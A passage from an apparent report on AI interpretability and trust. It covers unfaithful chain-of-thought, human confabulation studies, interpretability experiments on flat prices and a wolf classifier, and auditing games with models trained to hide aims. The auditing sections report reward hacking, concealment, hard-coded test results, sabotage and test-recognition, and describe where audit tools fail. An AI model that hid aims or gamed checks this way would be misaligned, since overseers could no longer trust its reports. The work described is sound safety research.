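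Some models may carry digits when they add. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists earlier studies that found components that pass on a carried digit in models with about seven billion weights. *Close enough?* (2026) describes an account by Wen and colleagues in which noise can push an internal carry signal across a digit boundary, so errors in ten-digit sums tend to be off by one. "I carried the 1" might therefore be roughly true of another model. But if a model that doesn't carry gives the same reply, we couldn't learn whether it's true by asking the model.

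### People who misreport their own reasons

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the false self-report arises because the model learned to explain sums and to do them in different ways. It learned to explain them by imitating explanations people wrote in its training text, and to do them through the gradual adjustment of its weights. Nothing in training required the explanations to match the computation, so when someone asks how the model added, its answer describes how people add.

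People do something similar. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

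In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words and then named the first example that came to mind in various categories. Those who had learned pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across all categories, learning such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. The students mostly gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

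Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their behaviour, but infer a plausible cause from common beliefs about why people do things. An outsider who hears about the situation therefore tends to give the same explanation. These explanations are right mainly when the true cause is also the obvious one. By the same reasoning, a language model's account of its arithmetic would be right if the model happened to add as people do.

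The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks disputed their reading of the stocking study in 2014, arguing that position may have affected the choice only indirectly. If shoppers look at the pairs from left to right, find no difference and settle for the last one, the immediate cause of their choice is a rule for breaking ties, and they are less wrong than they seem when they deny that position mattered.

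*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment that is harder to explain away. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of these cases, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

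Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even if we count those who later said they had suspected something. In the other cases, people explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers found hardly any difference in detail, emotion or certainty between these explanations and the ones people gave for their real choices. So the sincerity, detail and confidence of an explanation are not good evidence that it is true.

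### What keeps human reasons useful

It may seem unfair to criticize Claude 3.5 Haiku when people are this unreliable. Riedl (2019) points out in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that people invent stories to justify what they did, and that listeners accept these stories even though they know the stories don't accurately describe what happened in the brain. He suggests that AI systems could offer similar rationales to non-experts.

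But people also tend to act later on the reasons they have given, as the judge who cited remorse did. In a later study, published in 2014, Johansson, Hall and colleagues found that after people had received the wrong photograph and given a false explanation of why they preferred it, they became more likely to choose that face when they saw the same pair again.

A language model's self-report can have a similar effect, but only within one conversation. The model reads everything written so far, including its own words, before it produces the next piece of text. If we ask it to add 47 and 38 by the method it has just described, showing each step, it may write that 7 + 8 is 15, that it carries the 1 and that 4 + 3 + 1 is 8. These written digits become part of its input and can help produce the 85, so this time the model could really be carrying the 1. But the weights haven't changed, so when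 the next user asks for a sum in one word, the two paths will still produce the answer.

People also have to answer for their reasons, as the personnel manager Herbert would for rejecting April. Someone who challenges the model's explanation may get only an apology and another explanation of the same quality. The company that sells the model can be held accountable for it, as the shopkeeper can for his till, and can train the model to behave more consistently with its explanations. Users' grounds for relying on the model then come from the company's conduct, not from the model's statement.

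The model's self-report about 36 + 59 does justify the answer. Anyone can check that 6 + 9 is 15 and that 3 + 5 + 1 is 9, and so confirm that 95 is right, however the model reached it. In the terms Baum and colleagues use, the model gave a sound normative reason but the wrong motivating one. A user needs only the justification for a single sum, but it wouldn't be enough for a credit refusal such as CK's. It also doesn't help anyone predict how the model will do on harder sums. Someone who believes the model carries digits as taught in school may trust it with ten-digit numbers without good reason.

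### Reasoning written before the answer

The model described its method only after it had answered. Many newer models first write out their reasoning, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. The model can use this text when it answers, so the text is more likely to be true than an explanation written afterwards.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's written steps only sometimes match its internal ones. They matched on a problem that required the square root of 0.64, where the model took the square root of 64 both in writing and internally. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. Its written steps described using a calculator, although it had none. The researchers saw no sign of a real calculation and think the model guessed.

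In a third version, the user said he had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model had to find the cosine and multiply it by 5. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it had got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model changed its written reasoning to arrive at the new one. In the square root problem, the model found the right answer even when the user suggested a wrong one. A reader who saw only the text would have had no reason to trust the working for one problem more than the other.

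Tracing a graph for every answer would take far too long, so researchers use a simpler test to measure how often this happens. They ask a question with and without an addition that should be irrelevant. If the answer changes, the addition influenced it, and an honest explanation should mention the addition. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, and the models then chose A more often on new questions. In another version, the user suggested an answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers swayed in these ways, and only one mentioned the influence.

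In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option, and looked at the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a loophole gave high marks for wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

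In both studies, the researchers planted the influence, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions instead in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. For example, they asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. A model that repeatedly answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, is probably biased towards "yes" for a reason missing from its explanations. By their measure, this happened on 13% of question pairs with GPT-4o mini, 7% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and only 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. These figures are much more encouraging, but the test detects only hidden influences that lead to contradictions.

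The task probably explains some of the difference. A model can copy a professor's hint without writing anything down, but if a problem is too hard to solve without written steps, the steps have to contain much of the real calculation. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a reader on such tasks. Written reasoning is therefore more informative about long calculations than about simple biases, but a refused applicant such as CK would mostly want to know about the biases.

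### Translating activations into sentences

Another approach is to ignore the model's own explanation and have a second system translate its activations into words. The accuracy of the translation depends on how that system was trained. Riedl describes an early version, in which researchers collected people's explanations of how they did a task and trained a network to turn the internal state of a machine doing the same task into similar sentences. The results read like human explanations, down to the idioms. In a 2019 study by Upol Ehsan, Riedl and others, these explanations gave non-experts feelings of trust, rapport and comfort. But the network was trained to write what a person would say, so those feelings were no evidence that its explanations were true.

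More recent systems have better checks. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Adam Karvonen, James Chua and colleagues trained a language model, the oracle, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. They checked its answers on models trained to have a known secret, such as a word that the model hints at but never says. The oracle could often name the secret even though it appeared nowhere in the text. This is a fair test, but it covers only the kinds of secret that researchers have thought to plant.

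In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict, among other things, how their own output would change if particular activations were altered, then checked these predictions by altering those activations. Models were generally better at explaining themselves than at explaining other models, even when the explainer was more capable than the model it explained. This suggests that training can give a model some access to its own workings, which Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently lacked when it described its addition.

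Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, from 2026, don't require known answers. One network turns activations into a passage of text, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the text alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information about the activations the text must have captured. The passage can still be wrong in places, because a description with some false details can be informative enough to allow a close reconstruction.

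A translator may also guess from context. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Millicent Li and colleagues found that a system could do well on the usual tests without any access to the model's internals, because the input text contained enough information. A translator given "36 + 59" might well write "the model is carrying the 1", for the same reason that Claude 3.5 Haiku did. To rule this out, researchers have to ask about something that the text doesn't reveal.

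Jack Lindsey tested models' self-reports in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activations associated with a concept, inserted it into a model during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Since the concept appeared nowhere in the conversation, the model could hardly name it by describing what people usually say. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when he inserted it at the most favourable layer and strength. So a model's self-report can sometimes depend on what is happening inside it, but far too rarely for anyone to trust a given report without checking it.

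## Predicting flat prices: what people do when they can see how a model works

Some models are simple enough to read in full. One of them predicts what a flat on New York's Upper West Side will sell for:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a flat with one bathroom and 750 square feet, the formula gives $840,000. A real flat of that size sold for $849,000. The formula is the model's whole algorithm, so if people who have it still judge the model badly, the cause can't be a detail left out of the description.

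In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used this model in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The researchers publicly recorded their hypotheses before each experiment, so they couldn't adjust them afterwards to fit the results.

### One model shown in four ways

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. One group saw the formula above. Another saw a longer formula with eight features, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Two more groups used the same models as black boxes, so they saw the features and the predicted price but not the calculation. The last group had no model.

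Everyone saw all eight facts about every flat. The researchers built the two models and chose the flats so that the two models' predictions almost always agreed when rounded to the nearest $100,000. The four groups with a model therefore got nearly the same advice but differed in what they saw of the model.

After ten practice flats, each person with a model went through twelve new ones. For each flat, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves. The first ten of these flats were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers had made up one of those two, a 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula gives it a price of $1,516,000, which is $700,000 more than the same flat with one bathroom.

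Few buyers would pay that much for two extra bathrooms in a small flat. Psychologists call this kind of situation the broken-leg problem. A model may predict very well how often someone goes to the cinema, but we should ignore its prediction for the week that person breaks a leg. A sensible participant would follow the model on the ordinary flats and guess well below its price for this one.

### Predicting the model, following it and correcting it

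The averages for the ten ordinary flats come from the 2021 version of the paper:

| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between their own estimate and the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with two features | $132,000 | $155,000 |
| Formula with eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 |
| Black box with two features | $206,000 | $144,000 |
| Black box with eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 |

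The short formula clearly helped people predict the model's prices. People who saw the long formula did worse than those with a black box. The long formula subtracted money for each additional room, which may have confused them. Even people with the short formula were off by $132,000 on average. They could have worked out the answer with a calculator, but presumably few did.

People without a model mispredicted the prices of these flats by $331,000 on average, and people with one by $232,000 to $248,000. The model's average error was about $180,000, so people would have done better to copy its predictions. The researchers had expected people with the short formula to follow the model more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, but found no significant difference. Overall, the two groups who saw a formula made predictions about $12,000 further from the model's than the two who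 didn't.

On the flat with three bathrooms, where people should have departed from the model's prediction, the groups who saw a formula stayed closer to it. Their average estimates were $1.48 million and $1.38 million, compared with $1.36 million and $1.25 million in the black-box groups. People who had no model gave lower estimates than any of these groups. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth to match the rest of the United States, had much the same results.

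The argument from omission can't explain this, because the formula includes everything the model does. People needed to notice that a third bathroom adds little value to a one-bedroom flat. That is a fact about flats, and a description of an algorithm doesn't contain such facts. Similarly, a summary of the pneumonia system would not have mentioned that doctors treat asthma patients more aggressively.

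The formula does make the mistake easy to foresee for someone looking for one. The researchers saw that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the rest of the flat was like, and designed the three-bathroom flat to exploit that. They point out that this would have been much harder with a black box. But the same formula hindered people who were trying to price a flat.

### Why the formula got in the way

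In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve flats before they heard about any model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This let the researchers calculate how far each person had moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $900,000, learns that the model predicts $1.3 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved halfway toward the model's prediction, so the weight is 0.5. By this measure too, people gave the short formula no more weight than the eight-feature black box. Another group saw the same black-box predictions labeled "Human Expert" and followed them just as closely.

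But this time, people who saw a formula corrected the model's large mistakes as well as the others did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible reasons. In the earlier experiments, the numbers in the formula might have distracted people from the flat itself, while estimating the price first might have made them look at it properly this time. Alternatively, the earlier difference might have come from asking people to guess the model's prediction. People with the short formula could guess that the model would predict a high price, and that guess may have raised their own estimates. People with a black box had guessed lower, apparently because they wrongly expected the model to allow for the odd layout.

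The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step. It used only the two-feature model, and half the participants saw a warning in red whenever a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

| Average estimate for the three-bathroom flat | Formula | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| Warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |

Without the warning, the formula did harm even though nobody had guessed the model's price first. The harm disappeared when people were warned, and both groups did better.

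The researchers conclude that the formula probably caused information overload. This fits the results, but the short formula contains only three numbers, which isn't much information. The formula may also have made the high price look justified. After reading that each bathroom is worth $350,000, people may check whether $1.5 million is the right total and forget to ask whether the rule makes sense. A warning would help with that too. The researchers didn't record how people reasoned, so the experiments can't distinguish these explanations.

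These results may not generalise far. The participants were laypeople who received a fixed fee of $1 to $2.50, so a bad estimate did not reduce their pay. An estate agent with money at stake might study the formula more carefully. The model also overpriced all the unusual flats. Still, this was probably close to the best case for a summary, because three numbers described the model exactly.

### The snow behind the wolves

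Explanations have sometimes lowered people's trust in a bad model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, tested this with the classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. The researchers had deliberately trained it badly, on only 20 photographs, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did.

Researchers showed 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning ten answers from a classifier that labeled photographs as wolves or huskies. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students then saw the same photographs with pictures from LIME showing which parts had most influenced each answer. After seeing these, the number who trusted the classifier to work well in the real world fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as something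 it might be using rose from 12 to 25.

This probably worked better than the price formula because everyone knows that snow isn't part of a wolf. The students could see that the classifier was using the wrong thing without having to think of an unusual case. "$350,000 per bathroom" looks reasonable unless you think of a small flat with three bathrooms. The students had also learned about misleading correlations and were asked to judge the classifier, while the other participants were asked to price flats.

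The researchers acknowledge that their sample was small. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have spotted the snow on a second look, or guessed from the repeated question that something was wrong. Because the classifier was bad, any loss of trust counted as an improvement, so we can't tell whether the same pictures would also have lowered people's trust in a good classifier.

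Another experiment in the paper partly deals with that problem, because people had to choose between a better and a worse model. Both sorted texts into ones about Christianity and ones about atheism. The worse model got 94.0% right on texts from the same collection as its training data but only 57.3% on websites from elsewhere, since it relied on clues such as authors' names. The researchers had removed many such clues from the better model's training data, and that model got 88.6% and 69.0%. Someone who went by the usual test scores would have chosen the worse model. Online workers without expertise in machine learning looked at explanations of how each model classified a few examples, and were good at picking the one that would do better on new websites.

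In a follow-up, similar workers crossed out words in the explanations that seemed irrelevant to religion, and the researchers retrained the worse model without them. Three rounds took each chain of workers about 11 minutes and made the model much more accurate on the new websites. In these experiments, explanations helped people foresee a failure on unfamiliar material and fix it, and researchers hope a summary of a network will help people do the same.

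### Explanations that hide the bad feature

If people judge a model by whether it uses sensible features, someone can fool them by showing them only sensible features. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested this with bail decisions. They built a classifier that used race and gender to predict which defendants were risky. One of its rules classified a Black man who paid no rent as risky.

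They then had a program write a second set of rules that imitated the classifier's decisions. The program could not use race or gender, and it was rewarded for including features that people would expect, such as earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw these rules than when they saw its actual rules.

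Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that rules can be misleading even when they match all of a classifier's decisions. Suppose a classifier detains every Black defendant and releases everyone else. If all the Black defendants in the data rent their homes and all the others own theirs, the rule "detain people who rent" matches every decision without mentioning race. A rule that leaves out race can match the decisions, at least approximately, whenever the other facts about people are enough to work out their race.

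Such an explanation matches the classifier's outputs but misstates the steps that produce them, so the result counts more against surrogate models than against accurate summaries of an algorithm. It also suggests that showing people the real algorithm can help them judge a model. If 9.8 is a ratio of proportions, at most about one in ten of the experts who saw the real rules can have trusted the classifier. Like the price formula, those rules were a complete description, but a single mention of race was enough to show what was wrong with them.

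An expert who sees only the second set of rules cannot discover the deception, but someone with access to the classifier could do so by changing only a defendant's race and checking whether the prediction changes.

### Feeling that one understands

People are also poor judges of how much they have understood. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then had to write a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated themselves again, they gave lower ratings.

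Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Other researchers have found the illusion in children and in experts. Keil adds in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) that professional scientists' understanding may not be much less coarse than laypeople's.

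People may partly be confusing knowing how to use something with knowing how it works inside. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a wireless speaker "works" and wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio carries the sound. A person who can operate the speaker may therefore feel that they know how it works.

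A short summary of a network could easily create the same illusion. Someone who reads that the addition network "adds angles on a clock" may feel that they understand it until someone asks why it needs five circles. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion will grow as people get answers more easily from search engines and AI, and mistake shallow explanations for deep ones. This is conjecture, but a language model that explains itself fluently seems well suited to creating the illusion.

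Rozenblit and Keil's procedure also suggests a remedy, asking people to use their understanding before they rate it. The guessing step in the flat-price experiments did this. In the first experiment, people with the short formula rated their confidence in the model's predictions a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people with the eight-feature black box. But their guesses showed that they understood the model only roughly, and they didn't follow it any more closely than the black-box group did. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

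### Relying on a system only when it is right

Many studies test whether explanations increase trust. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, notes that earlier research found an increase only for some explanations in some contexts, although people often assume that explanations increase trust. But more trust isn't always an improvement, and in the study with the huskies, the explanations succeeded because they lowered trust.

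Success means that people rely on a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. To measure this, researchers can ask people for an answer before and after they see the system's advice. They can then calculate the percentage of cases in which people switch when their first answer was wrong and the system was right, and the percentage in which people keep their first answer when it was right and the system was wrong.

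Suppose a clerk has ten cases of each kind. Without explanations, she switches in eight of the first ten and sticks to her answer in three of the second ten, so she gets 11 of the 20 right. With explanations, she switches in nine and sticks in two. She now agrees with the system more often and probably says she trusts it more, but she still gets 11 right.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports a similar pattern among people who used several kinds of explanation, including one they could question in conversation. Those who trusted the system more were more likely to switch to its answer when the system was right, but less likely to keep their own when the system was wrong. The explanations increased over-reliance, partly because people felt they understood and trusted the system more. But people who scored better on a test of which features mattered also made better decisions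 with the system. The scores might just reflect who was more careful to begin with, but they were a better sign of good decisions than the feeling of understanding was.

Experiments with language models have had mixed results. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared the reasoning a model writes before its answer, a summary of that reasoning, and an explanation written afterwards. The full reasoning and the later explanation both made people more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. This is worrying because Turpin et al. and Chen et al. found that such texts often leave out what influenced the answer.

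In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people used a model to check factual claims. Seeing the model's explanations didn't make them over-rely on it more than seeing no explanation. They could also see evidence for and against the claims, and often used it to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations. People who said they relied heavily on the model used its explanations more, while those who relied on it less used the evidence more.

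These two results probably differ because of what people could check. The first experiment deliberately prevented people from verifying the answer, so they had little to judge by except how convincing the text was. In the second, they could compare the explanation with something the model hadn't written.

The explanations that have come closest to success give people something they can test against what they already know or can look up, such as the snow behind a wolf in a photo, a rule that mentions race, or a source for a claim. By contrast, a written account of how the model reached its answer mainly seems to make people more willing to accept the answer.

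In the flat-price experiments, people corrected the model better when they were warned that a flat was unusual, and seeing the model's formula did no harm when they had first estimated the price themselves. These were two of the most effective measures, and neither was an explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to give such warnings, and hiding the first model's formula until someone asks for it. They haven't tested either idea, and the warnings in their experiment were always right because the researchers had designed the unusual flats.

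## A model trained with a hidden aim: inspecting the inside as grounds for trust

People can correct a model that misprices unusual flats once someone warns them which flats are unusual, but nobody can warn them about an aim that nobody has noticed. To test whether auditors could detect a hidden aim, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have one, and described the experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

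The aim was *reward hacking*, which means getting high scores in training in ways the trainers didn't intend. For example, if the scoring program rates longer answers higher, a model can raise its score by padding. Marks and colleagues also trained their model to conceal its aim, so auditors couldn't rely on asking the model about it.

### An auditing game

The experiment was a game in which a red team planted the aim and four other teams, who didn't know what it was, tried to find it. Three of the four succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

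Auditors in such a game can question the model, search its training data or examine its activations. A chat model learns to conceal things when it writes as the assistant, so Marks and colleagues also had it write the user's next message or continue plain text outside any conversation, where knowledge it had learned to keep out of its answers might still appear.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that some of the teams in the game made productive use of tools for looking inside the model.

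Three of the four teams found the planted aim, which shows that people can do it. The result is weak evidence of how much the internal tools contributed, because there were only four teams and auditors differ in skill. The same people also can't repeat the audit with different tools, since by then they know the answer.

### AI agents as auditors

Researchers can have an AI agent play the same game repeatedly, starting afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that played it with chat, data search and interpretability tools. On its own, the agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

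The interpretability tools and the search through the training data were both key to winning. In one published example, the agent used an interpretability tool to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often. It then questioned the model about this, and the model's answers confirmed the hypothesis.

Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses in these results. The researchers developed and tested the agent on the same game, so it may do worse on others. The agent also sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways a person wouldn't, so its results may not show which tools would help human auditors.

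### Fifty-six models with something to hide

In *AuditBench*, a broader test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, another invented citations about AI safety, and another gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally.

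The researchers taught each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, using either conversations that showed it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. Some models only imitated answers that revealed nothing, while others also learned from examples of confessions to avoid. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. With this tool, a helper model wrote the openings of many different texts, and the audited model continued them.

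The effect of the five internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average change in success rate with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | up 6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation only | up about 1 point |
| Documents | Imitation and examples to avoid | down 3.5 points |
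| Conversations | Imitation and examples to avoid | down 3.8 points |

More information made the agent worse at its job in half of these cases. One tool altered the activations to make a model more honest, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. Models altered in this way often reported faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

Another tool was a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features and rebuild the activations from that list. Only a few features are active at a time. As in the replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a feature often responds to something people can recognise, such as hedging or a genre of angry music.

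Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped with some models. One of these was sceptical of AI regulation, which the agent discovered in only one of 16 runs when it could only converse with the model. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw active features for AI governance and criticism of governments, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight runs. Other tools did better even on this model. Activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's activations, led to 14 successes, and having the helper model choose the first words of the audited model's answers led to 15.

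One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. These were relevant evidence, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. People who saw the flat-price formula similarly failed to see what it implied.

### How realistic a planted aim is

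Researchers have to plant an aim to know whether an auditor has found it, but a planted aim may be easier or harder to find than one that arises on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief, narrow training changes only a small part of what a model represents. An aim that developed gradually throughout training might leave traces that are more spread out.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how well tools for inspecting a model's internals appear to work. A *model organism* is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known fault in order to study it. They checked whether published examples still resembled normal models in other respects, and many didn't. Some models trained to make yes-or-no decisions about buying cars gave no explanation when asked for one.

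This kind of damage can make tools for inspecting a model's internals look weaker than they are. The *logit lens* reads a model's activations partway through the calculation as if they were its final output, to show which words are most likely at that stage. Across 19 small models with planted quirks, the logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

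Training on documents can cause the opposite error. It sometimes left traces in the activations that pointed to the planted behaviour even when the text was about something else. In *AuditBench*, internal tools clearly helped only with models trained on documents, so that gain may be partly due to traces that a real hidden aim wouldn't leave.

Wang and colleagues suggest training model organisms by a gentler method and then blending their weights with those of the original model. They used this approach to build medical models with planted biases, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. But they judge realism by similarity to the original model, and nobody knows whether a model with an aim of its own would resemble the original.

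### Finding an aim and ruling one out

The auditors in these games wanted to know what the model was trying to do that it shouldn't, not to summarise its whole algorithm. The argument from omission is much weaker against an answer to that question, because an auditor can identify a hidden aim without describing the rest of the model. The statement "this model is sceptical about AI regulation" leaves out nearly everything about the model, but it's true, and anyone can confirm it by asking the model about a few laws.

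If inspectors find no hidden aim, it could still be in any part of the model they haven't examined, which for language models is most of it. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small one may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, researchers had found about 3% at most.

A clean audit is more reassuring if audits usually find the hidden aims that exist. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden aim, and that an audit finds 42% of these aims and never raises a false alarm. Then 958 models pass, including 58 with a hidden aim, so passing lowers a model's chance of having one from 10% to about 6%. If the audit found 90% of the aims, the chance would fall to about 1%. The 42% is how often Anthropic's pooled agents won an auditing game with a single model, so the rate for other models could be very different.

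Developers already use such audits before releasing models. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4, it used an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. This agent had found seven of ten planted behaviours in tests. In Claude Opus 4, the behaviours it found included a tendency for conversations to drift towards a state Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". The agent with interpretability tools also found notable behaviours, but the findings that Anthropic says it detailed in the *system card*, the report it publishes alongside a model, came from the conversations.

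Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's procedure for auditing models before release. A person working with an automated agent examined models without knowing which ones the researchers had trained to sabotage the company. The person and agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the test provides little evidence about whether the procedure would catch models that do hide it.

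The argument from reasons also looks different here, because auditors are trying to find out what the model is after. Their conclusion is the kind of claim people make when they take Dennett's intentional stance. Someone who knows that a model is trying to raise its marks by any available means can predict what it will do in situations the auditors never tried.

Graff would probably reply that nothing inside the model counts as taking something to justify an action. Even if he is right, auditors can still discover a tendency that ought to stop people from relying on the model, but they can't establish a commitment. The employer who treats his female staff well for bad motives would fail an audit of his aims. Another employer might pass because he had no particular aim regarding his staff, which would be no reason to think he was committed to them.

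### The case for running the model instead

Max Shen's *Trust in AI* (2022) argues that people who want to trust AI should pay less attention to its insides, because interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while being able to run the model freely is both.

He starts from the idea that we trust a system *to do* something. He calls this a contract, which specifies the tasks, the kinds of input and what counts as success. A model's trustworthiness is then the probability that it will fulfil the contract, given the evidence about its behaviour:

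trustworthiness = P(the model fulfils the contract | the evidence)

For a translation program, the contract might be to translate hotel reviews from Greek without changing their meaning. If we can run the program on as many Greek reviews as we like, we can estimate the probability that it fulfills the contract, even if we don't know how it works. Shen concludes that seeing inside isn't necessary. Doctors rely on heart monitors without seeing inside them, and people gradually come to rely on their pacemakers.

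He also argues that seeing inside a system is seldom enough to justify trusting it. Programmers may trust a very simple program after reading its code, but they test complicated ones. Researchers likewise don't approve a drug just because it should work in theory.

The audits support this second claim. In the published examples where internal evidence led to a correct answer, the agent had to talk to the model to confirm that answer.

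Shen does see uses for interpretability. It can help people discover, with little effort, what a model will do badly. In one of his examples, an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoons in the pictures, much as the wolf classifier relied on snow. Anyone who learns this can predict its mistakes without collecting new photographs. In the audits, too, internal tools were most useful for suggesting what to test. Interpretability can also help when people can't yet say exactly what they want from a model, for instance when they feel it is unfair but haven't settled on a definition of fairness.

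Shen uses *trustworthiness* to mean only a model's probability of success. He treats an AI system as a tool with no motives, so he leaves out benevolence and integrity, which matter when we trust people. In this report's terms, he is writing about reliance.

He treats trust in the people who deploy an AI system as a separate matter. Countries may be confident that one another's nuclear weapons work, for example, without trusting one another to use them well. Most readers of a system card can't examine the model's activations or repeat the audit, so a favourable report gives them reason to rely on the model only if they trust the company that wrote it.

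### A model that recognises a test

Some models behave differently when they detect a test. The dishonest lender's system, for example, gave fair scores to LIME's made-up applicants and unfair ones to real customers.

Shen has an answer in principle. He treats a model as a function that always gives the same output for the same input, counting any random numbers it uses as part of the input. The model can then behave differently in a test only if its inputs there differ from those in real use. Auditors who could give it exactly the inputs it will later receive would see what it will later do.

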